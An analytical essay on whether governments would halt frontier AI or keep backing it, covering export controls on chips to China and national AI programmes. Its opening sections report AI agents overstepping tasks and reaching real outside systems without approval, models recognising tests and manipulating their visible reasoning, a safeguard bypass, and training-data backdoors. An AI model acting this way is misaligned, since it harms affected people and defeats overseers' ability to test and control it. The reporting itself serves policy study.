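# Governments as promoters of frontier AI rather than restrainers

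## What it means for a government to promote or restrain frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write text, produce images, program and operate a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. Governments promote frontier AI by funding it, finding land and electricity for it, buying it for their ministries and armed forces, and showcasing it abroad. They can also restrain it by ordering a company to withdraw a model or stop training one, a power no other body has. People disagree about whether a government so committed to AI would use that power against a model that puts it ahead of a rival state. Much of the disagreement arises because even the developers know little about the models they have built.

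### Why nobody can show that a very capable model is safe

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, explains how developers make a frontier AI model. They set up a network of simple connected units and feed it huge amounts of data. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake, and after enough repetitions the network can do things that no programmer wrote instructions for. This takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

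Developers who work this way know what they rewarded in training but not exactly what the model learned. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that developers grow AI more than they design it, and that they lack a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations. The result can be a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Pachocki gives the example of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (models that act on a computer with little supervision) followed a rule against manipulating people but overstepped their task in other ways.

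Other cases came to light the same summer. In July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, noticed unusual data leaving their systems during a routine hacking test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without anyone's approval. Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models reached real outside systems. Testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million suspect transcripts and found no further case as severe, so such behaviour seems rare, at least in tests. Researchers worry about an extreme case called loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain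 it.

More testing helps less than one might hope. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which a model's performance before release does not reliably predict its behaviour afterwards, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. UK AISI found that two newer models refused to help with safety research less often than their predecessors, but it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Developers also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any.

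In aviation and nuclear power, companies submit a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such documents an "aspirational north star" and concedes that each new level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of those industries. So a government that demands proof of safety will not get it, and it will seldom get proof of danger either. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, in which a government may impose useless or harmful measures if it acts early and may leave the public exposed if it waits.

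### Four roles in one state

The government facing that dilemma has its own interests in AI. It is usually a sponsor, which gives AI developers money, land, energy, permits, legal protection or diplomatic backing. It is also a customer, especially through its defence and intelligence agencies. It sets rules for developers as a regulator, and it uses export controls to try to keep chips and models away from rival states.

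Export controls slow AI development in other countries, so they don't show that a government is restraining AI at home. A government can tighten them while opening a data centre for its own companies.

Different officials regulate, sponsor and buy AI, sometimes at different levels of government. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. It has promised to support state laws until Congress acts, and has endorsed four California bills. California may therefore regulate an American developer while the federal government is its sponsor and largest public customer. In Britain these roles are less separate. In his foreword to Bengio and colleagues' assessment, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, included the AI Security Institute, whose staff look for dangers in models, among the institutions that drive AI research forward.

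### Five degrees of restraint

"Restraint" covers any state action that limits AI, and the word hides large differences in cost. In ascending order of severity:

| Degree | Example |
|---|---|
| Restricting who may use a model | A government lets only vetted security firms use a model that is good at hacking. |
| Attaching conditions | California requires developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. |
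| Delaying release | A government holds up a launch for two months while its own experts test the model. |
| Stopping deployment | A government makes a company take a finished model out of use, as in the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models. |
| Stopping development | A government orders a company to end a training run. |

The last two degrees amount to a halt. Evidence that governments will impose the milder ones is only weak evidence that they would order a halt, because a company can usually satisfy a condition and carry on. When California and the European Union wrote rules for the most capable models, OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" explaining how its practices fit them. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company that September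 of releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of loss of control. If the accusation is right, the condition did not keep the models off the market.

Companies sometimes halt their own work. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such a pause binds only the company that chose it, which can also decide when to end it, while a government can bind every developer in its territory.

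### The argument that a government would not stop

The pessimistic argument has four premises, the last of which draws the other three together.

1. States expect large gains in security, growth and prestige from frontier AI.
2. Funding it and using it make stopping costlier.
3. The danger of a particular model is uncertain, while losing to a rival is easy to picture.
4. So a government would not stop a rival-beating model (one that would give its home state a lead over a competing state), even if nobody can show that the model is safe.

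Different people hold different parts of this. On the first premise, Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, report the claim that powerful AI would let the United States shift the international balance of power dramatically in its favour. They add that this may not be technically possible, but the premise needs only that governments believe it. Some people in the industry have encouraged the belief. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, cites a 2024 proposal by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, for a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly, keep key chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. (Carlsmith notes that such a coalition could also enforce safety rules.)

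The second premise is stronger for use than for funding. Money already spent is gone whether or not the state stops, so a level-headed government would ignore it, though ministers who announced the spending may not. Dependence is the money and time a user would need to do the same work without a given supplier, or without frontier AI at all, and a government that stopped would still have to spend them. An intelligence agency that has rebuilt its analysis around one model loses some of its ability to do that work when the model becomes unavailable. However, an agency that uses a model every day may also be the first to notice its faults.

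The third premise has force because a model of uncertain safety can be seen as a means of defence. Pachocki says the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. He warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and he thinks no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A defence ministry could easily accept the argument for defence and overlook these warnings.

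The conclusion that governments will promote frontier AI rather than restrain it is more a common expectation than a thesis one writer has worked out. Carlsmith says the most salient objection to working for serious restraint is that it is unlikely to happen, especially between countries, and he counts this among his own biggest concerns.

### The argument that it would

The opposing argument also begins with security. States want to survive and to control what happens on their territory, and a model that might escape human control threatens both, whichever country built it. An essay in Time argues that AI differs from a classic arms race, in which one side can get ahead and win. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case rushing is the losing move. Patell and Guest add that adversaries who see American AI as a threat to their survival may take extreme preventive action,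 so the United States might make itself safer by demonstrating that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. This is restraint in how a state uses its AI, which is compatible with building more of it.

States also have the means. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an online forum essay, argues that governments will probably take control of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) once they take its potential seriously. Its author expects national security officials to see the stakes before politicians do, and control to begin informally, with a couple of officials visiting each lab and asking to follow its progress. Officials could back these requests with export law, classification rules and the Defense Production Act, an American statute that gives the president powers over industry. The author disclaims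 any legal expertise and took the list of statutes largely from two chatbots, so it is only a rough sketch of the government's powers. According to the essay, governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and that of missile technology moderately, but failed to contain cryptography.

This case supports the optimists less than it first appears to, since a government that takes over a project because AI is powerful has a reason to keep the project going. The author expects governments to pursue AGI themselves while denying it to others, which would probably worsen the race between states. The author had met many alignment researchers who were certain that governments would not step in early enough to matter, and others who were equally certain that they would.

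Carlsmith makes the most careful case for restraint. He wants governments to "build the brakes" by acquiring the ability to stop before they know whether they will need it. He begins by arguing that the race may not have the structure people assume. Suppose two countries could each build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and the chance of human extinction is 50% if the home country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the home country does better to rush too, because coming first lowers the risk and leads to a better outcome if humanity survives. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points.

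The choice then depends on how much a government values a world that neither side dominates. If extinction counts as 0 and a surviving world led by the home country as 1, rushing against a patient rival is worth 0.5. Holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of the world that neither side dominates, so it is better for any government that values that world above about 0.56. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith's percentages are only illustrations, and he concedes that a government that does not believe in the danger may rush regardless, which brings the argument back to premise 3.

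He is more optimistic about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic. Governments already forbid some kinds of research, such as work on biological weapons, and the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. He would make it illegal to take the next dangerous step in AI development until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. This is formally a condition, the second degree of restraint, but it works as a halt for as long as nobody can make an adequate safety case.

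Stopping would be justified only if its benefits outweighed the harm of postponing whatever safe superintelligence could do against disease and other catastrophes. Carlsmith assumes that an average person faces a 0.75% risk of death each year and that civilisation faces a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, delay would be worthwhile as long as each year of it reduced the danger from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, if not for decades.

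Carlsmith's doubts about restraint are mostly about rivals. No neutral regulator stands above the United States and China, and inspectors who approved one side's next model would have to see secrets that the other side wants. Compute is fairly easy to monitor because it depends on a few chip suppliers and large data centres, but better algorithms let a developer do the same work with less of it. By a 2024 estimate, the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. AI that does AI research could shorten those times. Carlsmith concludes that a broad agreement on compute might hold for a few years, and he worries that restraint could concentrate power or hand a lead to authoritarian states.

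The optimists can also point out that governments have dropped technologies they once promoted, such as the American supersonic airliner, so sponsoring a technology does not commit a government to it forever.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Theories of why states seek security and growth bear on premise 1, as does the record of national champions, the companies a state favours to represent it in international competition. The best evidence on premise 2 is in budgets, land and energy deals, and the contracts of defence and intelligence agencies, which show how much a halt would cost and who would pay. Formal models of a race make premise 3 more precise, because building one requires stating how dangerous an AI model and how trustworthy a rival must look before a leading state does better to stop.

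Premise 4 is a prediction about how governments will act, so the most direct evidence for or against it is what they have done: the American interventions of 2026, and China's practice of promoting AI while controlling its output. Leaders' statements, opinion polls and crisis simulations are also relevant, but they are weaker evidence because the participants risk little. Cases in which states abandoned a technology test premises 2 and 4 together, since a sponsor did stop. Agencies with a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate it, also test both premises, because their records show which duty took priority.

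## Theory: why security and economic growth lead states to back AI

The first premise of the pessimistic argument is that states expect large gains from frontier AI. Besides prestige, they expect economic growth and security against other states. Growth and security usually support each other because a richer state can afford a stronger army, but they can also conflict, as they have over American chip sales to China.

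### The security motive

No authority above states can protect them from each other, so a government judges its own gains partly by comparing them with its rivals' gains. Suppose a trade deal would make the United States $10 billion better off and China $15 billion. Both would profit, but an American government that cares about relative gains might refuse, because China could spend the extra $5 billion on weapons. Joseph Grieco and other realist scholars used this argument in the 1980s to explain why states turn down profitable cooperation. Critics replied that relative gains matter only under some conditions, mainly when a state can turn its advantage into military force or when a small lead tends to grow.

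American policy towards Japan in the 1980s and 1990s fits the second condition. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) reports that the United States protected supercomputers more actively than steel, although steel was by far the larger market. Companies could apply what they learned from building one generation of supercomputers to the next, whereas steelmaking had become standardised and easy to copy. Frontier AI looks more like supercomputers, since developers use their current models to help build new ones.

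The security dilemma explains how two states that want only safety can still end up in a race. One state arms to defend itself. Its neighbour can't tell why it is arming, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both have spent money without becoming safer. In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress is clearly defensive, for example, but a tank can be used either to defend a border or to invade.

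Like tanks, AI models can be used for defence or attack. A model that finds flaws in software lets its owner repair its own networks or break into someone else's. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both defends American government networks and attacks foreign ones, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Officials in Beijing could hardly tell from outside how much of the agency's work with the model was defensive. Data centres can also switch between civilian and military work. Because AI is general-purpose, even ordinary industrial policy (state action meant to build up a chosen industry) adds to a country's military potential, and a rival may respond to a subsidy as if it were rearmament.

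It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. The answer may depend on how quickly defenders repair the flaws that models find.

### The growth motive

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it improves productivity across many industries, as electricity and computers did. Small differences in growth add up. After twenty years, an economy that grows by 3% a year is about a fifth larger than one that started at the same size and grew by 2%. A government that collects 30% of national income in tax would also collect about 30% of the extra income without raising rates, though it would collect less if AI moved income from wages to profits, which many countries tax more lightly.

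Governments also compete to host data centres. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at roughly $670 billion in 2026, about 2% of the country's output. However, hosting may bring in less tax than governments hope, because they attract these projects partly by offering tax breaks. Figures in *The Compute Coalition* imply that typical state tax breaks are worth roughly $300 million to a 100-megawatt American data centre over its lifetime.

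Fear of depending on foreign suppliers gives states both a security and an economic reason to back AI. In the First World War, a British blockade cut Germany off from Chile, which produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, an ingredient of explosives. In 1941 the United States stopped selling oil to Japan, which had bought 80% of its supply from America. Many American allies could become similarly dependent on foreign AI. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. They found no major AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

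### When a state should leave a technology to the market

A technology can be important without needing a government's help. Ding and Dafoe propose a formula for how strategic an asset is:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so companies take too little account of it. "Nationalization" here means how far the externality affects one country without affecting its rivals in the same way, not the seizure of companies. Because the three factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Machine guns, for example, are essential to an army, but most countries can easily make or buy them. Basic medical research has large benefits that companies can't capture, but rivals share those benefits.

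Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality that justify a government's attention:

- **Barriers to entry.** Some industries, such as aircraft engines, demand so much money and experience that companies won't enter them without state support. Ding and Dafoe call this the cumulative logic.
- **Spillovers.** Railways enriched farmers and manufacturers far beyond what the railway companies could charge them, so companies left to themselves would have built too few. This is the infrastructure logic.
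- **Supply risk.** A company that buys from the cheapest foreign supplier ignores what a cut-off would cost the whole country. This is the dependency logic.

Chips meet all three tests. Only a few companies can afford to make advanced ones, every industry that uses electronics improves when chips get cheaper and better, and armies and civilian companies rely on the same small group of factories.

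Models are a more mixed case. Their spillovers could be enormous, and Ding and Dafoe consider spillovers the main reason AI is strategic. Developing a leading model is also expensive. But rivals can copy methods and download any model whose developer publishes it, so part of the benefit crosses borders. Ding and Dafoe expected armies to struggle to keep a lead in uses that draw on open civilian research, such as image recognition, and to keep it longer where AI is part of a complex weapon. They also mention sabotage. An adversary can plant a hidden backdoor in a model by tampering with its training data, which gives a state some reason to prefer models built at home.

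The case for subsidising American data centres is weak, because it is hard to argue that a market spending 2% of national output is building too little. Companies do need government permits and connections to the grid. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. A country without large AI companies of its own has a better argument for spending public money, since it would be buying protection against being cut off by foreign suppliers.

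The formula is advice about what governments should do, and Ding and Dafoe give several examples of governments getting it wrong. In 1986 the United States treated its whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated five-year limits on imports. The limits held back new European suppliers that were making the country less dependent on Japan. The armed forces also overlooked their reliance on a single company, Avtex, for the rayon fibre in their missiles, until Avtex announced in 1988 that it was closing. A government that has decided AI is strategic may likewise back parts of the industry that need no help. Such mistakes don't affect premise 1, which requires only that governments expect a gain.

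### Inventing AI first or spreading it widely

In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies change the balance of economic power by spreading slowly through many industries, and that the advantage goes to countries with enough ordinary engineers to adapt them. He disputes the usual assumption of people who talk about an AI race, that the country with the best model gains the most. Germany led the world in chemical innovation in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power by spreading machine-based production across its factories. A century later, Japan excelled at memory chips and consumer electronics, while American businesses put computers to wider use. Ding's earlier paper with Dafoe suggested that AI would take decades to spread if it followed the pattern of previous technologies.

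If Ding is right, states still have a lot to gain from AI, but much less of the gain depends on having the newest model. A government that ended a training run could keep spreading the models it already had, so it would lose less than the idea of an AI race suggests. It would lose more by withdrawing a model that hospitals, banks and ministries already used, because on Ding's account most of the gain comes from such use. A government would therefore lose least by stopping a model before its release.

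But Ding's cases concern economic strength over decades, while a model that can break into a rival's networks could matter within weeks. People also had to redesign factories and write software before earlier technologies had their full effect, and AI can do some of that work itself. So his argument weakens premise 1 for growth more than for security.

### American chips for China

The United States has had to choose between the two motives when deciding whether to sell advanced AI chips to China. Sales earn money for American companies and keep Chinese developers using American hardware, but they also give a military rival more computing power. Ding and Dafoe described a similar conflict over the machines that make chips. American companies held about half of the world market, so an export ban would put pressure on China but could shift sales to European and Japanese competitors.

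The controls date from October 2022. Successive governments expanded them unevenly, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In August, it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain weaker chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue.

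President Trump made a larger concession on 8 December 2025. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, he announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips if the American government received 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau, which runs American export controls, had previously presumed it would refuse such sales, but now agreed to judge each application separately. Exporters had to certify that American customers would face no delay and that shipments to China would not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment before it left the country.

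The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collected its share through an import tariff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, a presidential proclamation of 14 January put a 25% tariff on imports of these chips but exempted those meant for a broad range of domestic uses, including data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, and chips bound for China must enter the United States for testing, so they incur the tariff. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, therefore treats the tariff and the testing requirement together as an export fee.

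The official reason for the change was commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. The bureau licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as approved, not as shipped.

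Beijing then held back most of the H200 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong and several large Chinese companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The chips outperform Chinese ones, but Beijing does not want to rely on American technology. Winston Churchill faced a similar choice when he considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, which would make its ships faster but require fuel from distant countries instead of British mines.

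On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this family to China and had no current plans to resume. The company gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, so even a 25% charge on the full price would have raised about $600 million for the government, too little to explain the policy by itself.

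In the same week, the United States tightened a different control. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American buyers, and formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the office that loosened the controls in January did not write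 this rule.

At the start of December 2026, American law still allowed licensed H200 sales, but Nvidia was making none. The episode shows that commercial interests can outweigh security concerns even when the rival is China.

### When security is a reason for restraint

People who fear AI and people who fear China now use some of the same arguments. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so a race led by them would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents, and conclude that democracies should build data centres faster. In its November announcement, the bureau calls the chips it controls "super intelligence" chips, a term others use for the AI they most fear.

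The Cairo Review essay objects to this merger and blames Anthropic in particular for too often combining two separate claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. It argues that the more catastrophic the danger sounds, the stronger the case for denying China technology, and the more reason Beijing has to see American labs as part of a military project. Each government then draws its own labs closer. The essay favours a proposal by Chris Lehane of OpenAI for an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could include China.

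The two claims are compatible in principle, because a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to make time for testing. But a government worried about relative gains will rarely think its lead is large enough for that.

Even so, a state that expects to gain from AI can have security reasons to restrain it, such as the risk of leaks. A model that a company offers to the public is also available to foreign spies, and a thief who copies the weights can run it without safeguards. In June 2026 the American government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of a more powerful Mythos model, because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. But fear of leaks is a reason to limit access to a model, and the government's own agencies can continue to use it. The Cairo Review essay predicts that the American government will move towards classified development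 and priority access for the state.

Secrecy doesn't protect a state from a misaligned model, and the danger grows as more agencies connect the model to their networks. Security is then a reason to halt, but misalignment is harder to prove. An expert can show officials a trick that defeats a safeguard, but can seldom demonstrate a model's aims as directly. Governments are therefore likely to act sooner on the fear that an enemy will obtain a model than on the fear that the model is misaligned.

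A government that ordered a halt would again face the security dilemma. Its rival could see that large data centres were still running but would struggle to tell whether they were serving customers or training the forbidden model. The rival might therefore continue its own work as a precaution.

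## Prestige and national champions

Prestige is standing in the eyes of others, so unlike security or wealth, it depends on other countries noticing. It also depends on rank. Ten countries can all grow by 3% a year, but only one can be the first to put a person on the Moon. Governments that want prestige therefore pay for visible firsts, including some that can't be justified on military or economic grounds. Such a government might back AI even where it expects little security or growth in return.

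### Bombs and rockets

Political scientists have studied this motive most closely in the case of nuclear weapons. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, compares three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb because it faces a foreign threat. In the domestic politics model, the bomb helps politicians win votes and helps laboratories and armed services win budgets. In the norms model, the bomb is a symbol of modernity and national identity. Sagan considered the usual focus on security inadequate. He used the norms model to explain why France built a bomb, which Charles de Gaulle saw as part of restoring French greatness. He also used it to explain why Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, when other states had come to admire countries without nuclear weapons. So a government that wants standing may build a technology or renounce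 it, depending on what others respect.

*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* replies that security considerations shape both domestic politics and norms, so Sagan's alternatives can't replace the security model. The dispute is hard to settle because the same bomb can serve both prestige and security. De Gaulle, for example, wanted a bomb for France's prestige, but he also doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris.

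In *The Price of Prestige*, Gilady compares states to people who buy luxuries. Economists call something a Veblen good if people want it more as its price rises, even when cheaper substitutes are available. Gilady finds the same pattern in showy space programmes and in weapons that a country does not need and cannot maintain, which governments buy to inspire awe. In AI, the cheaper substitute is a model that anyone can download for free, so a government that spends billions training its own looks rather like a luxury buyer. But it may also have a practical motive, because a government that relies on another country's AI risks having the supplier cut it off during a dispute.

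The space race is the clearest example of governments spending money for the prestige of being first. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first human into orbit. Eight days later President Kennedy asked his vice-president for a space project that promised dramatic results and the United States could win. They chose a Moon landing, partly because both countries would need a much larger rocket, so the Soviet lead would matter less. The programme cost about $25 billion. In 1970, the year after the first landing, NASA cancelled the last three planned missions, which would still have produced science but brought much less prestige.

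### How to recognise prestige

Leaders seldom admit to wanting prestige. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*, India and Pakistan sought prestige from their bombs, and the military reasons leaders gave for building nuclear weapons were often "weak and concocted". Other leaders mix their reasons together, and their statements don't show how much each one mattered. When President Trump announced a new military branch for space in 2018, he said it would be good for jobs and "great for the psyche of our country", as quoted in the Independent Institute's review of Gilady's book. In a private meeting in 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was not that interested in space and wanted to beat the Soviets, but the public did not hear the recording until 2001.

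The word "sovereign", which governments now attach to AI models, is just as ambiguous. It can mean protection against a foreign cut-off of access, business for local companies or national pride.

Governments' actions are better evidence of whether they want prestige. A state that does can be expected to fund a flagship project even when the returns in security and growth are low, announce it at summits, and name it after the nation. The funding is the strongest sign because it costs the state money. Summit announcements and national names cost little, and a government with purely military or commercial motives may use them too.

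### France and Mistral

Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. According to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026), President Macron made the company the standard-bearer of French innovation. On the eve of the AI summit he hosted in February 2025, he urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

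The French government has given Mistral more praise than money. The state holds only an indirect stake in the company, which investors value at $24 billion, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026). In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion in a round led by South Korea's Samsung. Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, calls this the largest sum a European technology company has ever raised and lists American, Asian and Gulf investors behind the "French champion". The government did announce €655 million for the whole AI field in June, but Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) considers this derisory beside the hundreds of billions invested in the United States.

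Mistral's models lag behind American and Chinese ones. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* attributes this to a shortage of computing power and capital, and describes how the company turned from competing directly with OpenAI to selling European control over data and models. In June 2026 the United States cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, which alarmed European governments and gave customers a practical reason to value even a weaker French model as a backup.

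The French presidential election in April 2027 may help separate the motives for supporting Mistral. If the support comes from Emmanuel Macron's wish for glory, it should weaken under his successor. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, denies that the company is Macron's "personal project" and expects European support to continue whoever wins.

### The United Arab Emirates, G42 and Falcon

Several state-backed organisations in Abu Dhabi build AI models. G42, a technology group chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, helped create Jais, an Arabic model named after the country's highest mountain, in 2023. The Technology Innovation Institute, part of Abu Dhabi's government research council, makes the Falcon models, which share their name with the national bird. A Falcon model topped a widely watched ranking of freely downloadable models in 2023, and in 2024 the council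 committed $300 million to a foundation to support Falcon's development.

Falcon no longer leads such rankings, and the institute now also makes models for local needs. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presents a model that the institute trained to handle the Emirati dialect and culture. The name sounds patriotic, but it also describes the model's purpose. The model has 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

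In September, a state university in Abu Dhabi launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models, according to *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026). "Fully open" means that the university published the training data and code as well as the models. Few leading developers do this, so the university could claim a world record without having the world's best model. The largest version has 375 billion parameters and scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. That is 30 points more than its predecessor scored, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026).

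The Emirates fit the prestige explanation fairly well, since they have repeatedly paid for models that have national names and hold records in narrow categories. But the spending has also brought some security returns. The Technology Innovation Institute has spun out three defence companies, which exhibited at an arms fair in Paris in June, according to TradeArabia's *Three Abu Dhabi defence AI startups debut at Eurosatory Paris* (2026).

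### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh. The crown prince chairs both the fund and the company. Humain builds data centres and sells software, including a chatbot based on its Arabic model, ALLaM.

The state is still spending heavily. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported on 1 November that the oil company Aramco had taken 49% of Humain and would contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, leaving the fund with 51%. The state also controls Aramco, so the deal largely moved money between state-controlled entities. A week later Humain signed a $667 million package of financing deals with Infra, a Saudi infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*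 (2026).

Most of this money is for infrastructure that could earn a commercial return. Humain plans 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. It has agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts for Cohere's next models, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public but has set no date, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

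ALLaM has not put Saudi Arabia among the leaders. In September 2026 the kingdom turned to a Chinese company, MiniMax, for an Arabic model (Al-Monitor, *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model*, 2026). A government that cared mainly about having a Saudi model would be unlikely to ask a foreign developer for help with one in its own language. Humain looks more like an attempt to earn money from AI after oil, with prestige as a secondary benefit.

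### South Korea's "national team"

South Korea organised its sovereign model programme as a public contest. According to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026), it began in June 2025 with five teams and a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Korean newspapers call the contestants the "national team AI", and the programme aims for second place in the world, according to Herald Economy's *'국가대표 AI' LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 '통과'* (2026).

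By August 2026 three teams remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. Each was to receive about 1,000 advanced chips for the next six months, at a total cost of roughly 120 billion won ($90 million), according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). The ministry had let 185 members of the public help judge the models, though their votes did not change the result.

The judges eliminated the start-up Motif even though it had the best score on the Artificial Analysis index, so the government cared about more than international rankings. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The index made up only a quarter of the marks, and the ministry judged Motif's model less useful in practice.

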